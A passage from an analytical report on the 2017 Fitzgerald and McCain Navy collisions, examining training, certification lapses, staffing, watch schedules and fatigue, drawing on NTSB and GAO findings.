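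The requirements called for sailors to "understand" radar and "discuss" the rules. The maneuvering board is the only collision-avoidance tool that the NTSB reports they had to demonstrate. A sailor can correctly explain what a radar's tuning control does without ever having used it to find a ship in clutter.

The US Navy found that it did not periodically test its surface warfare officers, who run its surface ships, against an objective standard after they qualified. Each ship decided its own refresher training. Under the Fitzgerald's previous captain, officers had weekly training on the rules of the road, but anyone who scored 100 percent on the test could skip later sessions and tests. As a result, mostly junior officers who had not yet qualified attended the weekly sessions, although the navigator said that qualified officers of the deck had to attend one every quarter.

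An international code requires merchant deck officers to take formal courses in radar, ARPA, electronic charts, the rules of the road and bridge resource management. They must pass a new radar and ARPA proficiency test when they renew their credentials every five years, according to the NTSB, and must familiarize themselves with a ship's equipment before starting their duties aboard. Their qualifications also depend on time served, whereas the Navy did not count an officer's days at sea or watches stood.

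The merchant system does not guarantee competence either. The US Navy's reviewers visited a maritime training institute that had assessed more than 1,600 merchant mariners in simulators. Thirty-five percent could not tune their navigation radar properly, and 36 percent turned to port when a collision was imminent, which is usually the wrong way. The Navy did not explain how the institute's clients were selected, so the figures may not represent merchant officers in general. They still suggest that poor radar tuning is common among people whose licenses require a radar test, and that copying the merchant rules alone would not have solved the Navy's problem.

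### Learning from shipmates

Much of the Fitzgerald's radar work fell to operations specialists, the enlisted sailors who plot ships in the CIC. The US Navy found that their schools did not teach them enough about operating and tuning surface search radars, and that training on board did not make up for it. Operations specialists had a course for beginners but no school for mid-level petty officers. Those who became surface warfare coordinators on destroyers like the Fitzgerald learned to track ships on their consoles entirely on the job.

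On-the-job training works when the people already doing the job know it well, and many on the Fitzgerald did not. A trainee in the ship's combat information center (CIC) could complete every line of the qualification booklet and still learn to track ships by pressing a button every few seconds, because the sailors signing the booklet tracked them that way.

The crew also had little time to practice. The tactical action officer, the CIC watch supervisor and the surface warfare supervisor all qualified in March 2017, after the ship's long stay in the shipyard and three months before the collision. During the repairs, the commanding officer had his teams study basic ship handling, prepare navigation briefs and work through scenarios on paper charts. These exercises were sensible, but watchstanders could not learn to pick out a radar echo on a cluttered screen by working on paper charts.

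Quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who plot the ship's position, also had gaps in their training. Until 2013, sailors who transferred into the specialty learned it entirely on board, and the basic school became mandatory only in 2015. When the Navy began sending senior quartermasters to its five-week navigation course for officers, 45 percent did not complete it. The Navy attributed much of this to difficulty with basic chart plotting and a 50-question test on the rules of the road.

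That failure rate is some of the best evidence in the review on whether equipment had eroded the crews' skills, because it covers chart plotting and knowledge of the rules, which electronic navigation is supposed to have weakened. But the course was also the first time quartermasters had been given the same instruction and test on the rules as officers. Some may have forgotten what they once knew, and others had probably never learned the rules to that level.

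### Officer training on compact discs

The Navy had also cut its officers' schooling. From 1975, new surface warfare officers took a 16-week course before joining their first ships. In 2003 the Navy ended the course, sent new officers straight to sea, and gave them the whole curriculum on compact discs to study on board. After about a year they went ashore for a three-week course, mostly on ship handling. People called the discs "SWOS in a Box", after the Surface Warfare Officers School.

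According to the GAO, the old course lasted six months and the change saved about $50 million a year. The GAO reported in 2010 that the Navy had no way to measure how the change had affected officers' performance, and recommended that it develop one. The Navy agreed but never developed one.

By then the Navy had found the discs inadequate. It added a three-week introductory course in 2008 and replaced it with an eight-week classroom course in 2012. In 2014 it added an advanced course for officers going to their second assignment, and in 2016 it lengthened the basic course to nine weeks.

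The Fitzgerald's OOD received her commission in August 2014, after classroom teaching had returned, so the discs cannot directly explain her decisions. They more likely affected her indirectly, because officers who had started with the discs would have been more senior by 2017 and would have been supervising and teaching newcomers. The US Navy's reviewers were evidently worried about this group, because they recommended extra training in ARPA, electronic charts and AIS for officers who had qualified without a classroom course.

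The restored nine-week course was long enough to teach only about half of the fundamentals and systems theory in the officers' PQS booklets, so the rest had to be learned aboard ship. In 2017 it included 81 hours in the classroom and 32 in simulators on navigation and ship handling. By November, five months after the Fitzgerald collision, the Navy planned to add 6.5 hours of classroom teaching and 4.5 hours of simulator practice on ARPA. It is unclear how much ARPA training the course already included, but the plan to add 11 hours suggests that the Navy thought it was too little.

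Once on board, new officers had to share the available watches and maneuvers, because for about ten years the Navy had assigned more of them to ships than there were posts, to ensure that enough would stay to become department heads. They had 18 months to qualify as surface warfare officers, which included qualifying as OOD. Some spent much of a two-year assignment in a shipyard. The Navy concluded that its policies made new officers value qualifying over becoming good at the work, and that many moved to another ship just as they were about to gain real experience.

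### Certifying a whole ship

The Navy also certified each crew in a range of skills, because qualified sailors can still make a poor team. A ship coming out of major repairs first had a navigation check ride, in which its squadron confirmed that the ship was safe to go to sea. The Afloat Training Group, a separate organization, then trained the crew and graded it in exercises. Destroyers based at Yokosuka had the check ride on the first day of sea trials and the final navigation exercise at the end of the same trip.

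The Fitzgerald and the McCain both passed their tests, as did the other two ships in the review, the cruisers Lake Champlain and Antietam. The tests covered little of what went wrong that year. The check ride dealt with narrow waters and poor visibility, and did not require assessors to observe a team working without the captain and the executive officer on the bridge. The Fitzgerald collided in clear weather, outside narrow waters, while both officers were below.

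The final exercises did not cover tracking other ships or using radar effectively. According to the US Navy, a bridge team could get satisfactory grades even if it did not work with the combat information center (CIC), or if a watch officer could not use a maneuvering board or use radar properly in open water. Assessors worked largely from checklists. When they tested the Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted poor communication between the bridge and other stations in their comments on most events. Their summary did not mention the problem, so the captain had to find it in those comments.

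Training ashore had similar gaps. The Navy's bridge simulators lacked a CIC. They also could not reproduce the steering and throttle controls of particular ships, so crews could not use them to rehearse a loss of steering. Enlisted watchstanders did not have to take the simulator courses, which were required for officers. A helmsman on the McCain could have practiced a steering failure only on the ship itself.

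### How ships sailed with lapsed certifications

The best-known evidence about training in 2017 concerns expired certifications. In September, the GAO told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June, including some for seamanship. Navy Times (2017) reported that more than two-thirds of these had been expired for at least five months. According to CNN (2017), eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

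The figure was more than five times as high as in the GAO's May 2015 report, so the earlier share must have been about 7 percent or less. The US Navy's own count is close to this, with completed certifications among its Japan-based ships falling from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016.

Ships based in the United States followed a 36-month cycle, with several months set aside for training before they deployed. Ships based in Japan followed a 24-month cycle, counted as available for missions whenever they were not in major repairs, and were supposed to fit training in between operations. According to USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017), the GAO's director for defense readiness told a House hearing that his office had found "no dedicated training periods" in these ships' schedules in 2015. The Navy had since drawn up plans to add training periods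 but had not put the plans into effect.

Then the demands on the ships grew, and training was the easiest thing to cut. Cruisers and destroyers in the Seventh Fleet averaged 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016, an increase of 40 percent. Missile-defense missions, patrols and exercises all took more time, and headquarters did not rank the tasks it received. Repairs also ran late because the Yokosuka yard's workload had grown faster than its capacity.

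A ship with a lapsed certification could sail if it had a risk assessment mitigation plan. The captain was supposed to explain in the plan why the crew had not recertified, what risks this created, how he would reduce them and when the crew would catch up. His superiors could then decide whether the ship was fit for its next mission. By 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one such plan. Almost all of them gave lack of training time as the cause and a new training date as the remedy, so they did nothing about the risk of sailing in the meantime, and the same lack of time could delay the new training too. The US Navy concluded that the plans had become an administrative formality, and recommended canceling all of them until inspectors had checked every ship in Japan.

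The Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain lacked six of ten, according to GAO documents described in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to the findings and reported in its review that both ships held their navigation certification. Both statements can be true if navigation was not among the GAO's ten categories.

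The lapsed certifications are weaker evidence about the causes of the collisions than they look, because the certification most relevant to avoiding other ships was current and had not tested whether the crews could avoid them. The lapse in surface warfare certification may have mattered more. None of the four ships held a current one, and theirs had expired nine to 17 months earlier. Its advanced exercises required the bridge and the CIC to cooperate to some degree, which the navigation exercises did not. The crews mainly lacked the practice that recertifying would have given them, which a waiver could not provide.

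### The sailors borrowed from the Antietam

On the McCain, the Navy did not follow its rule that a qualification is valid on only one ship. The junior officer of the deck, the boatswain's mate of the watch and the lee helmsman on duty during the collision belonged to the cruiser Antietam, which had damaged its propellers on a shoal in Tokyo Bay in January 2017. The Navy had lent the three watchstanders to the McCain to gain time at sea while the Antietam was under repair.

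The McCain's records listed the junior officer of the deck and the boatswain's mate as qualified from the day they came aboard, though according to the US Navy neither did anything to requalify. The lee helmsman did qualify on the McCain, within a few weeks of arriving. The Navy found that none of the three had been trained on the differences between the McCain and their own ship, which did not have the touch-screen system that the boatswain's mate and the lee helmsman were using.

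Lending sailors was reasonable in itself, because it let those from a ship under repair keep practicing and filled gaps in another crew. But neither the squadrons nor the surface force had a policy on which sailors to lend or how they should requalify. The review called for the Navy to write one by the end of November 2017.

Requalifying watchstanders might not have prevented the McCain collision. The lee helmsman had requalified and still did not notice that he had control of the steering. A rigorous Personnel Qualification Standard (PQS) process would have needed instructors who understood the steering system, and the ship had few if any.

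### Testing 164 officers of the deck

Between January and March 2018, after the collisions, the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School tested how well 164 officers could drive a ship. They were chosen at random from officers on their first assignment who had already qualified as OOD. Each took a written exam on the rules of the road and navigation, then handled a series of situations in a bridge simulator (U.S. Navy, *Surface Warfare*, 2018).

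| Result | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concerns | 27 | 16% |
| Some concerns | 108 | 66% |
| Significant concerns | 29 | 18% |

Navy Times (2018) reported, from an internal Navy message, that many of the officers struggled to react decisively when there was an immediate risk of collision, and Stars and Stripes also reported weak decision-making in dangerous situations. CBN News' *'Significant Concerns'* added that officers had trouble operating radars and the associated hand tools. It also reported that most managed to keep clear of other ships in the simulator, which makes the test results look less alarming than the headlines suggested.

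Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who commanded the surface force in the Pacific and had ordered the test, called the results "sobering". A day after the Navy released them, he told The Washington Times (2018) that the test had deliberately examined the least experienced officers, had produced the results he expected, and did not show whether anyone was safe or unsafe. He was right that "some concerns" is not a failing grade, but his point about inexperience is less reassuring because each officer had a captain's approval to take charge of a bridge.

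Because the officers were selected at random, the test is better evidence than the accident investigations of how common the problem was. With 164 officers, the margin of error on the 18 percent with significant concerns is about six percentage points, so it is fairly certain that a substantial minority had serious weaknesses. In *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency*, Cunha and Dearth (2019) studied how the officers' experience related to their scores and reported that the officers came from 61 ships, so the problem was not confined to a few crews. Cunha and Dearth had to rely on the officers' own reports of their recent experience, which fits the US Navy's finding that it had not been recording that experience.

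The test cannot show that skills had declined, because the Navy had no comparable results from earlier years. An officer who had never learned to use a radar well would get the same score as one who had forgotten how. The test also cannot separate the effects of automation from those of short courses and too little time at sea.

### Longer courses and what the audits measured

The Navy responded mainly with more schooling. The GAO's 2019 audit lists the hours of ship-driving instruction that officers had to complete early in their careers.

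| Course | Before the collisions | 2019 | Planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic course | 113 | 126 | 126 |
| New course before the first ship | 0 | 158 | 241 |
| New course after the first ship | 0 | 0 | 102 |
| Advanced course | 61 | 77 | 66 |
| Total | 174 | 361 | 535 |

Most of the increase comes from the two new courses, which combine classroom and simulator work. The Navy modeled the program on its training for littoral combat ships, small warships whose crews rotate and have less time to learn on board. It told the GAO that officers trained this way had in many cases outperformed others at sea and in assessments, though the Navy was judging its own program.

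The courses and new simulator centers in San Diego and Norfolk were to cost about $467 million through 2025. If the training discs saved $50 million a year for the seven to nine years before classroom teaching returned, they saved $350 million to $450 million. Before adjusting for inflation, the Navy was therefore planning to spend at least as much on rebuilding its officer training as it had saved by cutting it.

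The Navy also introduced logbooks in which officers record their watches and maneuvers, and ten skill checks over an officer's career. Seven of the checks were in place by August 2019. Some checks became harder to pass. Department heads seeking to qualify for command could previously retake the ship-handling test as often as they liked. In 2018 the school allowed three attempts, and five of the 256 officers assessed lost the chance to advance.

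These reforms address several of the weaknesses that the Comprehensive Review found, but the GAO could not tell whether they were working. The Navy had no system for asking officers across the fleet what they thought of the new training and no plan for analyzing the logbooks. Captains still had no common standard for approving an OOD, so an approval could mean something quite different from one ship to another, as it had in 2017.

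GAO staff visited 12 ships in early 2019 and spoke with about 225 officers. In 19 of 24 group discussions, officers said that junior officers had difficulty applying their ship-driving training on board. Some senior officers said they had to make up for a lack of skills the courses should have taught, such as driving in heavy traffic. The staff chose ships based on availability, so the answers may not represent the fleet. The visits took place before the first of the new courses began in June 2019.

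The only direct measure of progress was a smaller repeat of the 2018 test. Navy Times (2019), citing the GAO's audit, reported that by July 2019 the Navy had assessed 38 more officers and found them no better than the first group. This result is weak evidence about the new courses, because their first students graduated on 17 July and were unlikely to have qualified as OOD by then. With only 38 officers, chance alone could also shift the share with no concerns by about 12 percentage points, which could hide a modest improvement. The result does suggest that the early changes, which added 29 hours to the existing courses, had not made a large difference.

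Navy officials planned to stop these tests after 2021, although other assessments would not begin until fiscal year 2024. The new courses were due to reach their full length in 2021, so the Navy would have stopped testing just as the first fully trained officers were qualifying. The GAO recommended that the Navy run such tests routinely, and the Navy agreed, so it may have changed the plan.

Senior officials told the GAO that it could take 16 years or more to know whether the training had produced better commanding officers, which means about 2037 for an officer who began in 2021. Accidents are too rare to show sooner whether ship handling is getting better or worse. Navy ships had two minor collisions in 2019, one with a supply ship during a transfer at sea and one with a merchant ship at a pier in Montreal.

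In August 2020 the NTSB also recommended that the Navy review and revise what OODs across the fleet must learn about the rules of the road to qualify. The Fitzgerald's OOD had qualified under the existing requirements, which included discussing those rules and passing a written test on them.

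## Crew size, watch schedules and sleep

The number of qualified sailors on a ship affects how much each of them sleeps. A destroyer needs somebody at every watch position day and night, and only people qualified for a position can fill it. They take turns in groups called watch sections. If four people can serve as officer of the deck (OOD), each stands that watch for an average of six hours a day. If one of them transfers or falls ill, the other three average eight. They also have other jobs, such as running a department or maintaining equipment, so the extra two hours are likely to come out of their sleep.

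Tired people stand a worse watch. A Defense Department study completed in March 2021 and summarized by the GAO found that people who sleep too little are worse at complex mental tasks, communicating, deciding quickly and staying alert. A watch team needs all of these abilities to keep clear of other ships.

In March 2016 the civilian towing vessel Specialist struck a construction barge on the Hudson River and sank, and three of its crew died. According to the NTSB's *Reduce Fatigue-Related Accidents*, the probable cause was inadequate manning, which had left tired people navigating three tugs with an obstructed view. The NTSB was much more cautious about the Fitzgerald, calling it "conceivable" that the destroyer's level of manning had weakened its watch.

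### Numbers and experience on the Fitzgerald

The Navy measures a ship's staffing by fill and fit. Fill counts the people on board who have the right pay grade and occupational specialty for their positions. Fit counts only those who also have the experience, training and qualifications their positions require. People are always transferring or leaving, so the Navy sets targets below 100 percent for both.

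| Measure | Target | Fitzgerald, June 2017 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 95% | 93.6% | 1.4 points |
| Fit | 92% | 88.1% | 3.9 points |

The Fitzgerald had 293 crew members aboard. With about 300 positions, the ship was some four people short of its fill target and 12 short of its fit target. The 5.5-point gap between its actual fill and fit means that about 16 sailors had the right grade and trade for their jobs but lacked some of the required experience or training.

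These shortages were not large, and the watch on duty had all its main positions filled. Seven of the 20 people in the combat information center (CIC) had some responsibility for the surface picture. The NTSB judged that the ship was staffing its watches as the Navy required for Readiness Condition III, the state in which ships cruise when deployed. Under the same rules, a crew in Condition III should be able to keep going for up to 60 days, with the opportunity for eight hours of rest each day. The NTSB concluded from the Fitzgerald's work and rest records that the ship could not meet the rest rule.

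The ship was shorter on experience than on people. It missed its fit target by more than its fill target, and three of the main CIC watchstanders had qualified only that March. Adding an eighth person to the seven working on the surface picture would hardly have helped if those seven had taught him to use the radar.

A shortage of people could still have done harm by reducing the number of watch sections, which would have left less time for sleep. Each position on the Fitzgerald had at least three sections, and the ship added a fourth where it had enough qualified people. The NTSB did not publish how many sections covered the OOD or surface warfare coordinator positions, so it is unclear who would have slept longer with a fuller crew.

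### Smaller crews and longer working weeks

The percentages also depend on what the Navy counts as a full crew, a number it lowered in the 2000s under a policy known as "optimal manning". As part of this policy, the Navy raised the standard workweek, the number of hours that planners assume a sailor can work, from 67 to 70. In June 2010, GAO's *Military Readiness* criticized the Navy for making this change without the analysis that its own guidance required.

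If planners divide the total work by the hours one sailor can do, adding three hours to the workweek reduces a ship's requirement from 300 sailors at 67 hours to 287 at 70. The real calculation is more complicated, since a watch position must be filled however long the week is. Still, those 13 sailors are about as many as the Fitzgerald lacked against its fit target, and their absence would not appear in any staffing report, because the ship would no longer have positions for them.

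Planners also left out the work crews do in port. The Navy had not tested its assumption that it could exclude this work, although sailors told GAO auditors that in-port work was increasing. Navy Times (2017) reported that the Navy began studying in-port workloads only in December 2016. By then it had ended optimal manning and restored some positions but kept the 70-hour week.

The GAO published its next report on crew sizes on 18 May 2017, 30 days before the Fitzgerald collision. Using data on crews, costs and the condition of ships for fiscal years 2000 to 2015, it found that maintenance costs had risen by more than the Navy had saved on pay. The ships were also getting older over those years, so smaller crews may not explain the whole increase. The GAO warned that smaller crews might be working excessive hours, and recommended that the Navy reassess the standard workweek and examine in-port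 work.

The Navy accepted the recommendations and recalculated the crews of several classes of ship, including destroyers. According to the GAO, the requirements rose by 6 to 10 percent. A destroyer with a fill of 93.6 percent in June 2017, close to its target, had only 85 to 88 percent of the crew that the new requirement called for. The true gap may have been wider, because until 2021 the Navy tracked staffing against the positions it had funded, which were fewer than it required.

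The Fitzgerald's fit figure of 88.1 percent may also have been too high. *US Navy May be Overstating Crew Qualification Data* (The Maritime Executive, 2024) reports that the GAO found the Navy had been counting some sailors as a fit for positions for which they lacked the experience. The audit covered fiscal years 2018 to 2023, so it did not establish that the same counting rules had raised the Fitzgerald's figure.

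In the same 2024 review, the GAO wrote without qualification that crewing shortfalls had contributed to the 2017 collisions. For the Fitzgerald, the NTSB's word "conceivable" fits the published evidence better. The ship was probably more short-staffed than its own figures suggested, but nobody has traced a particular mistake that night to an unfilled position.

### How the watches rotated

The Fitzgerald's crew divided the day into five watches. Five-hour watches started at 02:00, 07:00, 12:00 and 17:00, and a four-hour watch started at 22:00. Five sections could each have taken the same watch every day, but with four sections, the one that stood the 02:00 watch next came on at 22:00 that evening, and then at 17:00 the following day.

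Each turn therefore began one watch earlier in the day than the last. Successive turns started less than 24 hours apart by the length of the watch the section moved back to, so the interval was 20 hours for the four-hour watch and 19 hours for a five-hour watch. In a position with three sections, each section moved back two watches at a time, and its turns started 14 or 15 hours apart.

| | Four sections | Three sections |
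|---|---|---|
| Start of each watch, in order | 02:00, 22:00, 17:00, 12:00, 07:00 | 02:00, 17:00, 07:00, 22:00, 12:00 |
| From one start to the next | 19 or 20 hours | 14 or 15 hours |
| Time off between watches | 14 or 15 hours | 9 or 10 hours |
| Pattern repeats after | 4 days | 3 days |
| Average time on watch | 6 hours a day | 8 hours a day |
| Nights broken by a watch | 2 in 4 | 2 in 3 |

The body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours and adjusts slowly. A sailor in a four-section rotation followed a cycle of 19 or 20 hours, which is a little like flying east across four or five time zones every day. The two broken nights were also consecutive. In that rotation, a sailor who stood watch from 02:00 to 07:00 was back on watch at 22:00 the same day, with the ship's working day in between.

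A three-section rotation was harder on sailors, partly because it shortened the intervals between watches. It also put each sailor on watch for eight hours a day, or 56 hours a week. If the planners' standard 70-hour week was meant to include watches, these sailors could spend only two hours a day on maintenance, paperwork and training without exceeding it.

Merchant ships avoid rotating watch times without needing more people. The ACX Crystal divided the day into six four-hour watches among three teams, and each team stood the same two watches every day. Its second officer had the unpleasant midnight to 04:00 watch, but his hours did not change. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau found the same arrangement on the tanker that hit the McCain, where the officers worked "4 On-8 Off". Each merchant team averages eight hours a day on watch, as each Navy section did with three sections.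 The merchant teams' hours stay fixed because six watches divide evenly among three teams, while the Navy's five do not. Four sections could also keep fixed hours if the day were divided into eight three-hour watches.

The Navy has since accepted that rotating watches cause high levels of fatigue, slow people's reactions and weaken their thinking. But they are a poor explanation for the Fitzgerald collision, because the destroyer had left Yokosuka only 14 hours earlier and the rotation had hardly started.

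### Sleep on the Fitzgerald

The watch was tired mainly because of the busy day before it. The evening's flying and the next morning's engineering drills were both for certifications, and the NTSB attributed the schedule partly to these requirements, so keeping certifications up to date reduced the crew's sleep. The ship had planned the events with its squadron's staff ashore, and the captain had approved them. The tactical action officer, who was also the ship's operations officer, described the planning to investigators and told them that she had no rest before she took charge of the CIC at 22:00.

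| Person | Sleep or rest reported | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | Awake from 04:00, with a nap of about an hour | Expected to pass ahead of the ACX Crystal; did not call the captain |
| Junior officer of the deck | Working from 07:00, with a one-hour nap | Saw the danger and advised slowing down |
| Tactical action officer | None | Did not have close ships tracked and reported |
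| Surface warfare coordinator | About 7 hours the night before and 3.5 hours before the watch | Saw nothing on his radar until the last minutes |
| Optical sight system operator | No figure; falling asleep on watch | Found the ACX Crystal too late |
| ACX Crystal's second officer | 12.5 hours of rest in the previous 24 | Never acquired the destroyer on ARPA |

The merchant officer's figure measures rest, while the others measure sleep. The NTSB also did not report how long the OOD had slept before she got up at 04:00 on 16 June. The 24 hours before the collision began at 01:30 that day, so she could have slept for at most three and a half hours in that period, with two and a half before she got up and one in her nap. When the ships collided, she had been up for 21 and a half hours apart from the nap.

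The NTSB concluded that several of the Fitzgerald's watchstanders were "likely" acutely fatigued and that this had affected their awareness of the situation and their response to the ACX Crystal. The OOD, the tactical action officer and the surface warfare supervisor had all slept little or not at all before the watch, and all three had made mistakes. The board reasoned that most people become fatigued if they sleep less than seven to eight hours in any 24, that one short night causes acute fatigue, and that repeated short nights build up a sleep debt that causes chronic fatigue. It also noted that alertness drops between roughly 02:00 and 06:00.

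The first part of the argument is strong because the OOD and the tactical action officer had slept so much less than seven hours that errors in their recollection would hardly matter. The point about the time of day is weaker because the collision happened half an hour before the low period that the board itself described.

The link between tiredness and particular mistakes is an inference, because nobody tracked the crew's sleep with monitors or tested their alertness. Investigators relied on interviews and work and rest records, which cannot show how the same people would have performed after a good night's sleep. Survivors of a fatal accident have reasons to remember being exhausted. They may also underestimate their exhaustion because, as the NTSB warns mariners, tired people often do not notice how badly they are performing until it is too late.

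Comparing the people on watch gives the fatigue argument little support. The officer of the deck and the junior officer of the deck each had a one-hour nap, but only the junior officer recognized the danger. The surface warfare coordinator had slept more than anyone else whose hours the NTSB reported, and he missed the ships too, although he said he became fatigued in the last hour of his watch. The second officer of the ACX Crystal was well rested but did not track the destroyer or sound the ship's whistle. A comparison of a few people in different jobs cannot show that fatigue was harmless, but it does suggest that rest would not have been enough to prevent the collision.

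Fatigue seems a more likely cause of some failures, such as the drowsy camera operator's slow reaction and the tired executive officer's decision to leave the bridge to an officer he did not trust. The tactical action officer's inactivity is harder to explain. Rear Admiral Fort attributed it to paperwork, but lack of sleep could also have kept her from taking much in, and both may have contributed. Fatigue explains much less about the auto-tracking that the crew had turned off, the AIS laptop that they avoided, or the briefing that nobody held, because those were habits or decisions from before the watch.

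### Sleep on the McCain

The evidence of fatigue is better for the McCain than for the Fitzgerald. According to Professional Mariner, which drew on the NTSB's report, the 14 people on the McCain's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24. The lee helmsman had not slept the night before, the conning officer had slept three hours, the executive officer four and the captain five. The executive officer and the captain both described their sleep as "poor".

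That average understates the problem, because the people most involved in the emergency had slept least. If the lee helmsman was one of the 14 and had not slept at all in that time, he, the conning officer, the captain and the executive officer averaged three hours of sleep, and the other ten averaged about 5.7.

The time of the John S. McCain collision is consistent with fatigue. It happened at 05:24, well inside the period when people are least alert, whereas the Fitzgerald collision happened before that period. According to Navy Times (2019), the NTSB also criticized the John S. McCain's rotating watch schedule because sailors could not rest at the same time each day.

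The board's finding on fatigue was firmer for the McCain than for the Fitzgerald. In the text that PassageMaker reprinted, the board stated without qualification that the McCain's watchstanders, "particularly the lee helmsman", were acutely fatigued. Yet it left fatigue out of its statement of probable cause for the McCain and included the Navy's poor fatigue mitigation in the one for the Fitzgerald, where the evidence is weaker. The likely reason is that the McCain's steering controls, and the crew's ignorance of them, explained that collision more directly.

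Fatigue could well have contributed to the lee helmsman's errors. He did not notice that his station had the steering or that he was slowing only one shaft, and lack of sleep makes such failures of attention more likely. But his own ship did not have this system, and even a rested sailor in his position might not have known where to look. More sleep would also not have corrected the helmsman's mistaken belief about the red button.

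The McCain's captain had scheduled the sea and anchor detail late to let his crew sleep, and the Fitzgerald's captain had gone below partly to rest. Both captains had too few people they could put on watch without wearing them out, and each chose rest over experience on the bridge. With more fully qualified people, they would have had less need to choose.

### Fixed watches and rest rules

The Navy knew about the problem with rotating watches before 2017. In a message on 3 May 2013, the command in charge of its surface ships recommended "circadian" watch bills, in which sailors stand watch and sleep at the same times every day. Captains could ignore the advice, and neither destroyer was following it four years later. On 20 September 2017, a month after the McCain collision, the same command ordered all its ships to adopt such schedules. It added a wider fatigue policy that November.

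The NTSB considered this a step in the right direction, but an incomplete one. A fixed schedule sets when sailors stand watch but does not limit their other work. An officer who has the 02:00 watch every night can get used to it if she can sleep from early evening. If she has drills, paperwork and meetings all day, she will be as tired as before. Neither the 2013 message nor the 2017 order set a minimum rest period, although the Navy had long had rest requirements for its aircrews.

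The international code that governs merchant seafarers' training has for years required them to get at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in any seven days. They can split the 10 hours into two periods if one lasts at least six. The OOD's day on 16 June would have broken this rule. The only rest in the NTSB's account of her day is a one-hour nap before she went on watch. Under the merchant rule, another officer would have had to take the 22:00 watch.

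The merchant rules give crews a number they can check before somebody goes on watch, but they do not guarantee that crews are rested. Officers on the Alnic MC recorded their hours on a computerized form that totaled them for each day and week, yet the second officer, whose watch had ended at 04:00, stayed up to prepare port documents behind a curtain on the bridge. The ACX Crystal had been calling at a port every day since 13 June, and the NTSB received no rest records for its master or its lookout. The NTSB's safety leaflet also lists fatigue accidents on tankers, tugs and fishing boats.

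After the McCain collision, the NTSB recommended that the Navy adopt the merchant standards for all its crews. The Navy chose its own version, which on paper is more generous. It provides 87 hours of off-duty time in a seven-day week at sea, ten more than the merchant minimum, and leaves 81 hours for work and watches.

However, a weekly total is a weaker safeguard against a single very bad day, like the one the Fitzgerald's watchstanders had, because sailors can make up the hours later in the week. The Navy's policy also limits the length of a watch and of a crew member's day, and requires captains to check their schedules against both limits and to treat fatigue as a risk when planning. A captain who did this properly would have caught the problem on 16 June. In April 2020 the NTSB closed its recommendation as an acceptable alternative, on condition that the Navy carry out its plans.

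The Navy ordered a new schedule for every surface ship before it had a regular way to measure whether sailors slept longer as a result. At the time, it was working with the Naval Postgraduate School and a Navy health laboratory on a way to measure fatigue across the fleet.

### What audits have found since

The GAO made the first independent check by surveying a random sample of surface warfare officers in 2020. Of the 351 who gave usable answers, 143 had been at sea in the previous year and had stood watch as officer of the deck, tactical action officer or the equivalent in the engine room. From the answers of these 143, the GAO estimated that 14 percent of such officers had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and that 67 percent had slept five hours or less.

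Because the group was so small, each figure could be off by as much as ten percentage points. Only 41 percent of the officers replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the figures would still be bad after any plausible correction. Ships were applying the 2017 policy inconsistently, and the Navy did not have good enough information on why sailors were losing sleep. The Navy tightened the policy in December 2020 and directed ships to follow it.

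A later GAO review reported that, by the Navy's own account to Congress, sailors across the surface force slept an average of 5.25 hours. Navy policy says ships should make 7.5 hours available. The GAO had reservations about the data, which came from a voluntary survey. Each crew takes the survey twice in 36 months, and 43 percent of sailors completed it in fiscal year 2022. The Navy had begun two pilot programs in 2020 to get better information.

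The average of 5.25 hours is 21 minutes more than the McCain's bridge team slept in the day before its collision. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a survey average and the other covers 14 people on a single night, but it suggests that what the NTSB called acute fatigue on the McCain was close to an ordinary night in the surface force. Most crews that slept as little did not have a collision, so fatigue alone cannot explain the McCain's. But because short sleep is so common, a Navy watch team is likely to be tired when something else goes wrong. The GAO cited Navy data in which long periods without sleep reduced sailors' effectiveness to levels comparable with intoxication.

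Hours in port were no better. Task & Purpose, reporting on GAO interviews with crews, wrote that sailors on one ship worked 80 hours a week in port and up to 100 as they prepared to deploy. Other sailors said their workdays regularly exceeded 16 hours. Crews with the worst hours are more likely to describe them, but an 80-hour week is ten hours above the Navy's standard, and Navy planners had not accounted for work in port. Efforts to fix poor training could add to the load. The GAO warned that the Navy had not allowed for the time enlisted sailors would need for a new program of courses, some of which they were to take on board.

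Staffing appears to have worsened. The GAO found that surface ships had 8 percent fewer enlisted sailors than they required in October 2016 and 15 percent fewer in September 2020. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that in November 2023 the fleet needed 84,379 enlisted sailors and had 70,705 aboard, a 16 percent shortage, though this count included submarines.

Some of the increase in the shortage may come from the Navy counting the work more accurately. If the Navy raises a ship's crew requirement by 8 percent and nobody leaves, a shortage of 8 percent becomes one of 15 percent. The Navy did raise the requirements of several ship classes by about that much in these years. Crews on those ships may have been about as short-handed in 2016 as in 2020, even though the figures did not show it.

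The GAO has continued to connect staffing with safety. *GAO Says Navy Understaffing, Lax Penalties Increase Fire Risks* (Briseño, December 2025) reports the agency's finding that staffing shortages were adding to the danger of fire on Navy ships. In another review, the GAO surveyed the executive officers of 232 ships and submarines. According to The Maritime Executive, 63 percent of them said that completing repairs at sea with the sailors they had was moderately to extremely difficult.

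The official shortage figure also excludes sailors who are assigned to a ship but unavailable because they are ill or on loan elsewhere. Stars and Stripes reported that the Navy does not track the number of these sailors. The Fitzgerald's fill rate of 93.6 percent may well have included its absent radar technician.

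## What studies have measured about skills when work is automated

Shipowners and navies can sail with smaller crews partly because machines now do work that sailors used to do. Many people suspect that anyone who stops doing a job by hand gradually loses the ability to do it. This is plausible, and researchers have tested it, mainly with pilots, doctors and laboratory volunteers.

### Bainbridge's argument

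*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the suspicion that people lose skills when their work is automated. It is mostly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

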